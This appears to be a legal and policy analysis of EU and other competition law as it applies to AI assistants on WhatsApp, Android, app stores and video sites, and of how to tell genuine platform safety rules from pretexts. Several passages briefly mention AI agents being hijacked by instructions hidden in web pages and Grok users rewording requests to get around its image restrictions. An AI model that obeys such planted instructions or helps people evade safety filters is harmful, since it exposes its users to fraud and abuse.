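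The ban's wording also fit the problem poorly because it restricted companies by type rather than by how many messages they sent. A bank whose AI answered millions of customers could stay, while a new assistant with a thousand users had to leave. Days before the order, Meta also launched its own AI agent for businesses that use WhatsApp, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

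In public, Meta mainly defended the ban by citing the purpose and capacity of its interface, not the risk that outside assistants might leak private conversations or trick people into sending money. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a messaging service that removed an assistant for leaking users' messages. The order restores the old terms as a whole, so Meta can presumably still act against an assistant that breaks its ordinary rules on spam or fraud.

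Meta also complained about who benefits, calling the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for WhatsApp's business services, in a statement that Chan quotes. The Commission answered that free replies were Meta's own policy until October 2025, so OpenAI gets nothing that Meta had not already given it. This is a good answer to the charge of overreach, but it doesn't fully address the complaint about subsidy, because someone has to pay for the traffic, and OpenAI can afford to pay more easily than a small shop can.

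Some of Meta's supporters treated the dispute as one between American and foreign companies. ITIF's *Why the EU's Push to Open WhatsApp to Third-Party AI Assistants* (2026) argued that the intervention threatened innovation at a leading American company and would give foreign competitors an enormous advantage. Ribera replied that half of the companies that complained about Meta were American. The competitors that gain the most users may also be American, given how many people were using ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

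Finally, Meta argued that AI companies have other ways to reach people, saying in February that the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel for these chatbots". This argument might have won the case under the *Bronner* test, but the test the Commission chose required only that losing WhatsApp could make it harder for rivals to compete. That 50 million people used ChatGPT on WhatsApp suggests the channel was useful even to a company with a popular app of its own.

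But showing that access to WhatsApp was useful doesn't prove much. Some of those 50 million users probably also had the ChatGPT app, and others could have installed it when the WhatsApp version closed. To prove an abuse in the main case, the Commission would do well to find out how many switched to the app. If nearly all of them did so within a month, Meta's argument would look much stronger, at least for the larger assistants.

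### Objections to the order

Schrepel has compared the order with 108 Commission decisions and EU judgments since 1974 about access to a dominant company's facilities. In several of these cases, a dominant company had cut off an existing customer, and the Commission and the courts considered the earlier supply within the case law on refusals to supply. In one case, about spare parts for watches, the Commission held that earlier supply alone was not enough to prove an abuse. In the WhatsApp case, earlier access helped the Commission avoid the case law on refusals to supply altogether.

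*Android Auto* gave the Commission good grounds for this step, since the CJEU had treated the access Google gave others as a sign of the platform's purpose. But of the 676 Commission decisions Schrepel examined, only the WhatsApp decision cites the judgment. The Commission has used a new test in a procedure that requires it to show only a likely infringement, and the EU courts have not yet ruled on whether it read the judgment correctly.

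Schrepel also objects to the requirement of free access. The Commission had never before imposed one in an order under Article 102, and *Android Auto* itself allows the owner to charge an appropriate fee. The Commission has not said what Meta could lawfully charge, although it has ruled out fees of €0.0490 to €0.1323.

The Commission can reply that a temporary order should preserve the situation before the dispute, and that in October 2025 the price was zero. Calculating a fair fee would have required detailed evidence about Meta's costs and taken time that the Commission thought rivals did not have. This is a reasonable defence of a free period of several months, but a weaker one if the period could last three years, because that would give the Commission enough time to work out a fee and amend its order.

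A cost-based fee might be small. If carrying a message cost Meta a tenth of a cent (an invented figure), an assistant's maker would pay €0.60 a month for a user who received 20 replies a day. Many makers could afford this, and Meta could no longer say that other businesses were subsidising them.

### The appeal and the IMS Health precedent

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision. As of early December, the court did not appear to have suspended the order or ruled on the appeal.

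Meta can take some hope from an earlier case. In 2001 the Commission used interim measures to order IMS Health, which sold data about medicines, to license the structure in which it organised its data. The court suspended the order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the measures. Houthoff thinks this was probably one reason the Commission did not use interim measures again until 2019.

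Meta can point to the same two weaknesses. The legal test is new, and the danger that the market will tip is a forecast. But IMS was ordered to license something to others, while Meta has to resume a service it used to provide and briefly offered again in May. That makes it harder for Meta to argue that complying seriously harms it. Its best argument is probably that it must provide the service for free, since its costs will grow if the assistants become popular.

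If the court cancels the order, Meta could charge its fee again while the investigation continues, and those who want EU lawmakers to relax the conditions for interim measures would have a stronger argument. Even if the court upholds the order, the Commission must still prove the abuse to the full standard before it can fine Meta for the ban or the fee.

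## What do platform laws require in advance?

The European Commission's order against Meta came almost five months after the ban took effect for assistants already on WhatsApp. EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to avoid this kind of delay. A gatekeeper has six months to comply once the Commission designates its platform. It must then be able to show that its measures work, even if no rival has complained.

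### Three duties and their gaps

Under Article 6(5) of the DMA, a gatekeeper may not favor its own services over similar ones from other companies when it crawls, indexes or ranks content. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The article has no exception for security. A search engine can presumably still demote dangerous sites, but only under a rule that it also applies to its own services.

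Article 6(7), on interoperability, requires the gatekeeper to give other companies free access to "the same hardware and software features" that its own services use through the operating system. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity, provided it justifies them.

Integrity roughly means that the system keeps working as its maker designed it. An assistant that secretly rewrites a phone's settings damages the phone's integrity. An assistant that reads someone's email with permission and then sells what it learns seriously wrongs that person, but the phone still works as designed. It is therefore unclear how far the exception covers privacy and fraud, the main worries about AI agents.

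Article 6(12) requires gatekeepers to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to businesses that use their app stores, search engines or social networks. They must also publish the terms and offer a way to settle disputes. This could help the maker of an AI coding app that Apple rejected for something it allowed in a competing app. But the article doesn't cover video sites, marketplaces or messaging services, where several of the AI disputes have arisen.

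| Conduct | Most relevant DMA duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine puts its own AI service first | Article 6(5) | The AI service may count as part of the search engine |
| A phone lets only its maker's assistant control other apps | Article 6(7) | The maker may invoke the integrity exception |
| An app store rejects a rival's AI app | Article 6(12) | A strict rule can still be fair |
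| A video site removes clips made with a rival's generator | None that clearly fits | Article 6(12) omits video sites |
| A messaging service bans outside assistants | None that clearly fits | The DMA's messaging duty helps only other messaging services |
| A marketplace blocks an outside shopping agent | None that clearly fits | Article 6(12) omits marketplaces |

Article 6(5) applies to ranking on video sites, but it protects rivals of the gatekeeper's own services. A clip made with Google's Veo belongs to its creator. If YouTube recommended it ahead of a clip made with another company's generator, Google would probably not be favouring its own service as the article defines it, even though Veo would benefit.

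### What the Google Search decision means for AI answers

The Commission's main decision on ranking is *Case DMA.100193* (2026), which led to the €460 million fine on Google in July. According to Rijo, the Commission asked whether each Google service in the search results was distinct from the search engine, whether other companies offered something similar that Google also ranked, and whether Google gave its own version more prominence, for example through pictures, a larger box or more interactive features. One of the nine services that failed this test was a solitaire game that Google had developed and put in a box on the results page.

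The Commission needed to show only that Google gave its own service more prominence. Unlike in the older *Google Shopping* case, it did not need evidence of how much rivals depended on Google's traffic. The Commission also held that Google does not treat a rival equally if the rival must become Google's business partner to get the same prominence.

The decision does not cover Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode. For them, the first question, whether a feature is a separate service from search, would be the hard one. The Commission accepted that search results can take any form, including a direct answer. A feature becomes a separate service when people can use it to compare offers and begin a purchase, or to do something unrelated to searching the web. By that standard, an AI answer that explains how mortgages work is probably still search, but one that compares lenders and starts an application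 is probably a separate service.

A feature can also count as a separate service because of where its content comes from. The Commission treated Google's sports results as a distinct service partly because Google built them mostly from data licensed from a chosen group of suppliers. If Google settled its dispute with publishers by licensing articles from a fixed group and writing its AI answers mainly from those articles, the same reasoning might bring the answers under Article 6(5).

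Google had 60 days to comply. In September it changed its European results to show one specialised search service prominently at the top and two others in less detail, according to exchange4media's *Google revamps Search in Europe, warns of lower quality* (2026). Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" (quoted in The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud*). Google has an interest in saying so, but the Amazon experiments described earlier make it plausible that some users will miss the old layout.

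The Commission does not appear to have announced whether the new layout is good enough. If it isn't, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of Google's average daily turnover. That is roughly €49 million a day based on 2025 turnover of about €357 billion, so ten days of penalties would exceed the fine. Google has also proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million* (2026) records that talks about them will continue.

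### Opening Android to rival assistants

The most detailed rules so far for a platform owner's AI came on 16 July 2026, when the European Commission told Google how to open Android to competing assistants under Article 6(7). The Commission used a specification proceeding, in which it spells out what a duty requires without deciding whether the company has broken the law. The resulting rules are binding but carry no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

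About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* identifies 11 Android features that AI services need and that Google had reserved, wholly or partly, for its own services such as Gemini. The Commission groups them into invocation, context, actions and resources.

A phone assistant needs four things to order someone's usual pizza hands-free. It has to hear its name while the phone is asleep, which is called invocation. It needs context to know what the usual pizza is. It has to act by opening the delivery app and placing the order, and it needs the phone's resources to keep working with the screen off.

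| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that many apps keep on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions before the user asks | Yes |
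| Context | Ambient data | Follow live sound, camera images and the screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Perform set tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models that come with the phone | No |
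| Resources | On-device model implementation | Run its maker's own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all of this free, including on Android phones that other companies make. It can't make a rival's version harder to switch on than its own. When it adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time. Structured integration also covers several of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

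Google also can't reserve a feature for whichever assistant the user has chosen as the default. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) points out that Google had given central access to app data only to the default assistant. Because only one assistant can be the default, anyone who wanted to try a rival's assistant properly had to give up Gemini first.

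Google must make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their names at once. The Commission's April draft had set a 1 January 2027 deadline for many of the features. The extra seven months may be reasonable, because engineers have to rebuild parts of an operating system safely. But the Commission justified its WhatsApp order by arguing that AI markets can tip quickly, and on that view a year is a long time for Gemini to keep its advantage.

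### Who decides whether an assistant is safe?

For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google writes these standards itself but cannot add commercial conditions. It must publish a draft by 1 February 2027 for the Commission and other companies to comment on, and the final version by 1 May 2027. It must accept applications from that day and decide each one within four weeks. A developer that applied immediately could therefore have an answer about two months before the features are due.

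The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google". Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an academic commentary on the decision, notes that Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

Google's criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. The Commission's guidelines use the same four words for companies that both regulate and compete. The criteria in the decision itself are less precise. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If a certifier shows an assistant 1,000 web pages with hidden instructions and it obeys ten of them, whether it passes depends on a threshold that Google has not yet set.

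Gemini's result on the same 1,000 pages would be a useful comparison. If Gemini obeyed 15 and kept its access, a rival that failed the test for obeying ten would have a strong complaint. But the Commission describes certification only for other companies' apps, so Gemini may never have to take the test.

The five features are also the ones a competing assistant needs most. Without a certificate, the assistant in the pizza example could hear the request but couldn't open the delivery app. Somewhat oddly, an assistant may need a certificate to turn down the brightness but only the user's consent to monitor the microphone and camera continuously. This may be because phones already have permission prompts for cameras and microphones, while outside apps have had much less opportunity to control other apps.

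Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. Some such power is necessary, because an agent that is emptying people's bank accounts can't be left running until an appeals body meets. But the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and Google itself assembles it. Wolters Kluwer adds that Play Protect, Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps, has a record of false alarms. A false alarm in the week a start-up launches its assistant could do lasting damage. The section on remedies covers whether certification by a competitor can work at all.

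### Why did Apple get less discretion?

In March 2025 the Commission had been much stricter with Apple. Its decision, also under Article 6(7), covered the iPhone features that headphones, smartwatches and other devices need to work with the phone. Apple wanted some say over which companies could use them. The Commission answered, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that deciding who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". A gatekeeper could not exclude companies just because it did not trust them, since trust is subjective and nobody else can verify it.

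The Commission also read the exception narrowly. It said that EU lawmakers had considered letting gatekeepers rely on cybersecurity and data protection, but chose integrity alone. The DMA's wording supports this. Article 6(4), which opens phones to outside app stores, mentions measures that help users protect their security, so the lack of similar wording in Article 6(7) looks deliberate.

The Android scheme is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. It lets Google set privacy and security standards. Some of its conditions also concern the developer's reliability, such as whether the developer keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI, and these come close to requiring that Google trust the developer.

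The most likely explanation, which the commentary also considers, is that the Commission thinks AI agents are more dangerous than headphones. This is sensible, since a badly made agent can send messages in its user's name and spend the user's money, whereas badly made headphones might drop a call or, at worst, eavesdrop. But Article 6(7) has the same wording for both. According to FSFE's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle* (2026), Apple has already argued before the EU's highest court that the interoperability duties raise questions of proportionality. It can now also ask why Google is allowed to screen outsiders and Apple is not.

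Compliance may be harder to check for Android than for the iPhone. The Apple decision set measurable targets for one wireless feature, including its speed. *All for one and one for none*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary written before the final Android decision, found no clear equivalent of these targets in the April draft for the feature that listens for an assistant's name. The final decision replaced some of the draft's requirements for specific technical connections with a requirement for equal results.

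A rival can check a published connection by measuring how fast it responds and comparing the result with Google's description. If Google instead promises equal results, somebody has to test whether the rival's assistant works as well as Gemini on real phones. The Commission also reduced the number of progress reports that Google must publish, so outsiders have less to check. The looser wording has some merit, though, because a requirement for a specific connection could be out of date before Android 18 appears.

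### Does opening Android make phones less safe?

Google challenged the Android decision at the EU's General Court in September 2026, along with a second decision that orders it to share search data with rivals, including some AI chatbots. Google says the two decisions will "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's search histories (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and Google's deadlines still apply unless the court suspends them.

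Google's public argument has so far been much more specific about search than about Android. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reports that Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, warned of "irreversible harm" to privacy because people type medical and relationship questions into Google. That concern has little to do with whether an outside assistant may operate a delivery app.

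Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary from a blog about Apple, makes the Android argument in more detail. It compares the result to a personal computer on which unfamiliar programs run in the background and drain the battery. It also warns that assistants may copy people's data to the cloud or that Meta may use the data for advertising. These risks are real, and asking for consent does not remove them, because many people tap "allow" without reading. But the commentary is wrong that Google may apply no checks. An assistant may need a certificate before it can search the data that other apps keep on the phone or act inside those apps. The commentary's objection is stronger for the microphone, the cameras and background running, which the certification scheme does not cover.

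*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the European think tank network EPICENTER, objected in April that the Commission had designed its measures for chatbots and had no way to revise assistants' access as they become more autonomous. The claim about chatbots is overstated, since the draft already covered assistants that carry out several steps inside other apps. The concern about revising access is fair, because the power to suspend an assistant deals with one bad product but is less useful if a whole feature proves too dangerous to open.

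The think tank ITIF objects on jurisdictional grounds in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026). It argues that the Commission designated Google's operating system but is now regulating the separate market for AI services. This is true, but Article 6(7) seems to intend it, because the duty exists to help companies whose services depend on the gatekeeper's operating system and compete with the gatekeeper's own services.

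Scott Morton, writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel shortly before the final decision, defends the Commission's approach. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it loses them as customers. Google kept its monopoly in search partly by paying for default positions on phones, which deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. Authorities in Europe and the US then spent more than a decade trying to undo the result, largely without success. Scott Morton concludes that keeping the AI market open now is easier than reopening it later.

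The comparison with search is more persuasive about the phone features than about the danger of a monopoly. Scott Morton accepts that competition among AI companies may be stronger today than it was among search engines when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. ChatGPT became very popular without a wake word on Android. Equal access may matter most once people expect an assistant to do things on the phone as well as answer questions.

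On safety, Scott Morton argues that users are asking for assistants that can read their email and check their bank balance, and that a platform can set standards for the companies that provide them. This is a good argument against an outright refusal, but it doesn't settle who should write the standards, which is the weakest part of the final decision.

A bigger practical threat is that Google could comply by taking features away. If Gemini lost its special access to Android in Europe, rivals would be on equal terms with it, but users would be worse off. According to Daring Fireball, this would be unpopular because people already have the features, but it may appeal to Google more than building tools for its competitors. Apple has already chosen to hold a feature back, saying in June 2026 that it would delay its new AI version of Siri in the EU because of the DMA. Scott Morton expects Apple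 to lose customers if Android phones offer a choice of good assistants, which would put pressure on it to give in.

Hardly anyone may also end up using the new access. Apple built a way for other companies' browser engines to run on European iPhones, but no company has released one, according to Daring Fireball. AI companies have more to gain from Android than browser makers had from the iPhone, but they too would have to build something that works only in Europe.

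### The Digital Services Act and content rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services deal with the material people post, covers some of what the DMA misses on video sites. Under Article 14, a platform that restricts such material must apply its rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Under Article 17, it must give the person affected a specific explanation when it removes material, lowers its visibility or stops paying for it, so the duty applies to YouTube's decisions about who earns money from AI video. Larger platforms must also offer a complaints process and access to an outside body that can review the dispute.

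A creator who lost income over a clip made with a rival's generator could therefore demand a reason and argue that YouTube had not been objective. The generator's maker is in a weaker position, because the platform owes its explanation to the creator. Platforms also send their explanations to a public database, which can show that a removed item was synthetic. They don't have to record which company's tool made it, so researchers can't use the database to check whether a platform is more lenient with content from its own tools.

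The DSA offers little protection to an assistant that loses its connection to a platform. It mainly covers what users post and largely excludes private messages.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

British law gives the regulator more freedom to tailor its rules. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority first decides that a company has "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then writes rules for that company. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The June 2026 order on publishers' content is one of the resulting rules.

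A company that breaks a British rule can defend itself by proving that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and that it could not achieve them any other way. A platform's safety rule could qualify for this defence, which Article 6(5) of the DMA does not offer.

Germany began earlier, in 2021, when Section 19a of its competition act let the national authority identify companies of "paramount significance" across markets and then bar them from particular practices. The authority has identified Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It can forbid such a company to favour its own offers, including by installing only those on a device or building them into its other products. A built-in AI assistant fits that description quite well. The company may show an objective justification, but again it bears the burden of proof. Unlike the DMA's duties, the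 German prohibitions don't apply until the authority issues a decision.

Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to let other companies use operating system functions at the same level of performance as their own services. They may refuse for reasons that include cybersecurity, privacy and child protection, but only if the aim would be difficult to achieve by a less restrictive method. The law thus includes both the justifications that the Commission did not let Apple use and the test of less restrictive alternatives that decided *Epic v. Apple* in the US. An AI developer in Japan could accept that Apple's concern is genuine and still win by showing that a narrower rule would address it.

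### The American bill that failed

The US came closest to a similar law with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced in October 2021. It would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it.

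The bill contained an explicit safety defence. As introduced, it let a platform escape liability by proving that its conduct was narrowly tailored, not a pretext, and necessary to protect safety, privacy or the security of the platform. That would have reversed the burden of proof applied in *Epic v. Apple*. The owner of the hypothetical marketplace would have had to justify both its ban and the exemption for its own tool, much as it would in Europe.

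Some supporters of stronger competition law still thought the defence too weak to protect content moderation. In 2022 four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked for wording that would protect it explicitly. They feared that platforms would be sued for removing hate speech and other harmful posts. The defence might have covered many such removals on safety grounds, but a platform would have had to prove its case each time, and some platforms would probably have left the posts up instead.

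## How can a genuine safety rule be told from a pretext?

A platform that has to prove a danger before it acts will sometimes act too late. Instructions hidden in a web page can hijack an AI agent, as Brave's researchers showed with Perplexity's Comet, and attackers can repeat a successful trick on thousands of accounts the same afternoon. People also use AI tools to make fake investment videos or sexual images of classmates. If a flaw in a shopping agent costs users €50,000 a day and a careful study takes 60 days, waiting for the study costs them €3 million. If the platform blocks the agent at once and the study clears it, the agent's maker loses two months of business, which may well be the smaller loss.

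The platform owner can also have good reasons for withholding its evidence. Publishing the details of an attack teaches others to repeat it, and publishing the exact point at which a filter removes a fake video lets fraudsters aim just below it. The owner's own tool may also be safer, because the owner can read its code and fix it quickly. But to outsiders, a genuine safety rule looks much like a pretext, because in both cases they see an unexplained ban that helps the owner's product.

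### When a platform is too lenient

In January 2026 Apple and Google came under pressure to be stricter because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Three US senators wanted X and Grok removed from the app stores. They warned that inaction "would undermine your claims in public and in court" that the stores are safer than direct downloads, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office. They pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps used to report immigration enforcement after political pressure.

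Apple's security defence against Epic succeeded partly because Apple's employees check apps in ways that a malware scan cannot. If Apple enforces its rules only when convenient, a court has less reason to believe that Apple needs them for security.

Apple had been acting in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter Apple sent the senators on 30 January. Apple had found both apps in breach of its guidelines and asked for a plan to fix them. It rejected Grok's first update as inadequate. It later decided that X had largely solved its problem but Grok had not. It threatened to remove Grok before approving another version. NBC News, which obtained the letter, reported that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests.

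Critics suspected that the app stores are lenient with rich developers that have large audiences, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. Grok's maker got several chances to repair harm that had already happened. Two months later, by contrast, Apple removed the coding app Anything under a rule meant to prevent harm. Such leniency can distort competition as much as strictness can. A small company that delays its image generator for three months to build proper filters loses customers to a large one that launches without them and negotiates afterwards.

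But Apple may have been slow with everyone. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites a Mashable report on an investigation which found that the two stores had hosted dozens of "nudify" apps. These are unlikely to have all had powerful owners. Apple also had an unusual reason for caution, because Musk's companies were already suing it for favouring ChatGPT over Grok and would probably have called a removal retaliation. Competition law can make a platform too lenient if the platform fears that every safety decision will end up in court.

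### Six questions to ask

An investigator can't read a company's mind but can ask six questions about its rule:

- Did the company document the risk before it wrote the rule?
- Does the timing match the launch of the company's own product?
- Does the company's own tool face the same test?
- Would a narrower rule protect users about as well?
- Who decides whether a tool passes, and who hears appeals?
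- Did the harm fall afterwards?

Two questions deserve the most weight: whether the company tests its own products the same way it tests rivals' products, and whether a narrower rule would address the same safety risk. Both concern the rule's effects on users and rivals. Documents and the rule's timing are mostly evidence of why the company adopted it.

### Documents and timing

Documents that help show whether a safety rule is genuine include complaints, reports from outside researchers and records of attacks that predate the rule. What the company told others is also evidence. A platform owner that believes a rival's assistant leaks messages would normally tell the assistant's maker and warn its own users. Hilti failed to give such warnings properly when it called its competitors' nails dangerous.

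A lack of past incidents on record does not prove that a safety rule is a pretext, because the rule may respond to a new kind of attack. A long record of incidents can also mislead if the company tested outside agents more than its own. If its safety team spends 900 hours testing outside agents and 20 hours testing the company's agent, most of the faults it records will be in the outside agents. An investigator should therefore ask for the records on both, and give little weight to a risk assessment written after the first legal complaint.

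The timing of a rule is easy to establish but hard to interpret. A ban issued three weeks before the platform's owner launches its own assistant deserves suspicion, especially if the people who wrote the ban knew the launch date. But a new technology tends to lead to rules and products at about the same time, and a company learns what can go wrong with an assistant by building one. An owner with bad motives can also wait six months to avoid suspicion. The most useful record is usually the first internal proposal for the rule, with the names of those who asked for it.

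### Does the owner's tool face the same test?

The best evidence is how the platform owner's own AI tools do on the safety test it sets for others, with the same pass mark and the same penalty for failing. On a video site, an investigator could also submit similar clips from several tools without telling the reviewers which tool made each one, and compare their decisions.

An average harm rate for all outside AI tools can hide large differences between them. Suppose a video site hosts 60,000 videos from outside tools, of which 300 (0.5%) are harmful, and 40,000 from the owner's tool, of which 160 (0.4%) are harmful. The outside tools look slightly worse. But if one outside tool made 10,000 of the videos and 200 of the harmful ones, the others together made 50,000 videos, of which 100 (0.2%) were harmful. That is half the rate of the owner's tool, yet a ban based on the average would remove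 them too.

Applying the same test to every tool can also be unfair. If a platform owner requires every video to carry a record in a format that only its own software writes, its own tool will pass easily. Different tests are sometimes reasonable. For example, an assistant that runs entirely on the phone doesn't need a data centre inspection. An owner that exempts its own tool from a test should have to name the risk that the tool lacks and say which test covers the risks it has instead.

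### Would a narrower rule do?

Other platforms' experience can help distinguish a genuine safety rule from a pretext, as Adobe's acceptance of labelled AI pictures did for stock libraries. A trial of a narrower rule or the opinion of an independent authority can also help.

If the invented video site bans outside tools, it removes their 300 harmful videos and 59,700 harmless ones, but leaves all 160 harmful videos from its own tool. The site could instead screen every video with software that detects 80% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Screening would remove 368 of the 460 harmful videos and about 995 of the 99,540 harmless ones.

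| Policy | Harmful videos removed | Harmless videos removed | Harmful videos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban outside tools | 300 | 59,700 | 160 |
| Screen only the outside videos | 240 | 597 | 220 |
| Screen all videos | 368 | about 995 | 92 |
| Ban outside tools and screen the owner's videos | 428 | about 60,098 | 32 |

Screening every video removes more harmful ones than the ban does, but only one-sixtieth as many harmless ones. If these figures are right and the owner can afford screening, safety can't explain why it chose the ban alone.

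But a narrower rule often works less well in practice than its description suggests. Screening removes fewer harmful videos than the ban if the software detects less than about 65% of them. The software may also become less accurate as fakes change from year to year, and the people who propose screening don't have to answer the complaints when it fails.

The figures for the ban are also optimistic, because they assume the site knows which tool made each video. Fraudsters have a strong reason to hide this, but most honest creators don't. If half of the harmful outside videos are unlabeled and go undetected, the ban removes only 150 of them and still removes nearly all the harmless ones.

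The owner's best reply is that it could ban outside tools and also screen its own videos. This would remove 60 more harmful videos than screening everything, but it would also remove about 59,100 more harmless ones, or 985 for each extra harmful video. Few people would accept that trade-off to remove misleading holiday advertisements, though many would accept it to remove sexual images of children. But an owner who accepts it for that reason should probably close its own tool too, since the 32 remaining harmful videos come from that tool.

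### Appeals and results

Even a good rule needs a way to correct mistakes. Nearly three-quarters of the videos that the screening software removes are harmless, so it matters a lot who reviews the removals. An investigator should find out whether the criteria are in writing, whether the people who sell the owner's AI tool have a say, how long a decision takes and whether anyone outside the company can overturn it.

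The form of an appeals process can mislead. A panel may look independent even though the owner picks its members and writes its criteria. A small number of appeals may mean that developers are satisfied, or that they expect to lose and can't wait for a decision. Some attacks leave no time for a hearing, so a company that decides alone and within an hour is not necessarily acting in bad faith. Whether it holds a hearing afterward matters more than how it made the first decision.

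A fall in harm after a rule takes effect doesn't prove that the rule worked, because companies usually write rules after a bad month. If a marketplace normally receives 240 fraud reports a month, has 400 in March and bans outside tools in April, reports may well fall to 250 by May even without the ban. Comparing it with a similar marketplace that kept the tools would show whether the ban made a difference. Fraudsters may also have moved to the owner's tool or to another site, so the investigator has to count harm there too.

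A rule that actually reduces harm may still be broader than necessary. Removing every AI video, for example, would reduce the number of harmful ones, but it would also remove harmless ones.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's rule on tracking for advertising is the fullest precedent for a protective rule that a platform owner applied unequally. Since April 2021 Apple has required other companies' apps to ask users' permission before combining their data across apps and websites to target advertisements. Apps ask through the App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt, a window that Apple largely designed. If the user agrees, the app receives an identifier that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps.

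France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million over the prompt on 31 March 2025. In *Decision 25-D-02* (2025), the authority accepted that a dominant company may protect users more than the law requires and that the prompt gave users more control over their data, but it objected to how Apple had implemented the prompt.

Apple left no room in its tracking prompt for the information that French privacy law requires, so an app's publisher had to show a second window. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, while one refusal was enough to block it. If 40% of users agree in Apple's window and three-quarters of those agree again in the publisher's, the publisher gets permission from 30%. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, advised that a "marginal improvement" would let one window serve both purposes without weakening users' protection.

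Apple applied a looser standard to itself. It did not ask users for consent to use their data for advertising in its App Store until it released a new version of its phone software in September 2021, and the CNIL fined it for this. Since then, Apple has shown users a single consent window for its own advertising.

Apple replied that people did not realise how much companies were tracking them and that no less restrictive measure would have worked as well. It also said the rule applied to every publisher in the same situation. This is literally true, because the rule covers combining data from different companies, and Apple says it uses only its own. The French authority answered that one company's records on its logged-in users can be just as intrusive. Many users probably do see a difference between a company that keeps its own records on them and one that tracks them across other companies.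 This might justify wording the two requests differently, but it is hard to see how it justifies asking twice.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million that December for the same double request. Like the French authority, it did not challenge Apple's aim of protecting privacy, but it found that Apple could have achieved the same protection in a single step. Its *Executive Summary* adds that Apple's commissions and advertising revenue both rose. Bitdefender's *Italy Fines Apple $116 Million over Consumer Privacy Rules* reports that Apple will appeal and has repeated that its rules apply equally to all developers.

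The Italian case began with a complaint from Meta, which is not a neutral party on tracking. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, the authority treated Apple's conduct as an exploitative abuse, meaning that Apple imposed unfair terms on the businesses that depend on it. The authority therefore did not have to prove foreclosure. An AI developer could use the same approach to challenge a needlessly burdensome safety check, even if the developer were still growing.

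Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, compared the wording and layout of Apple's two prompts. Other companies' apps had to ask about "tracking" beside a warning hand symbol, while Apple asked about "personalised advertising". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who found the order of the buttons especially damning. Apple put the refusal first in the prompt for other companies and last in its own.

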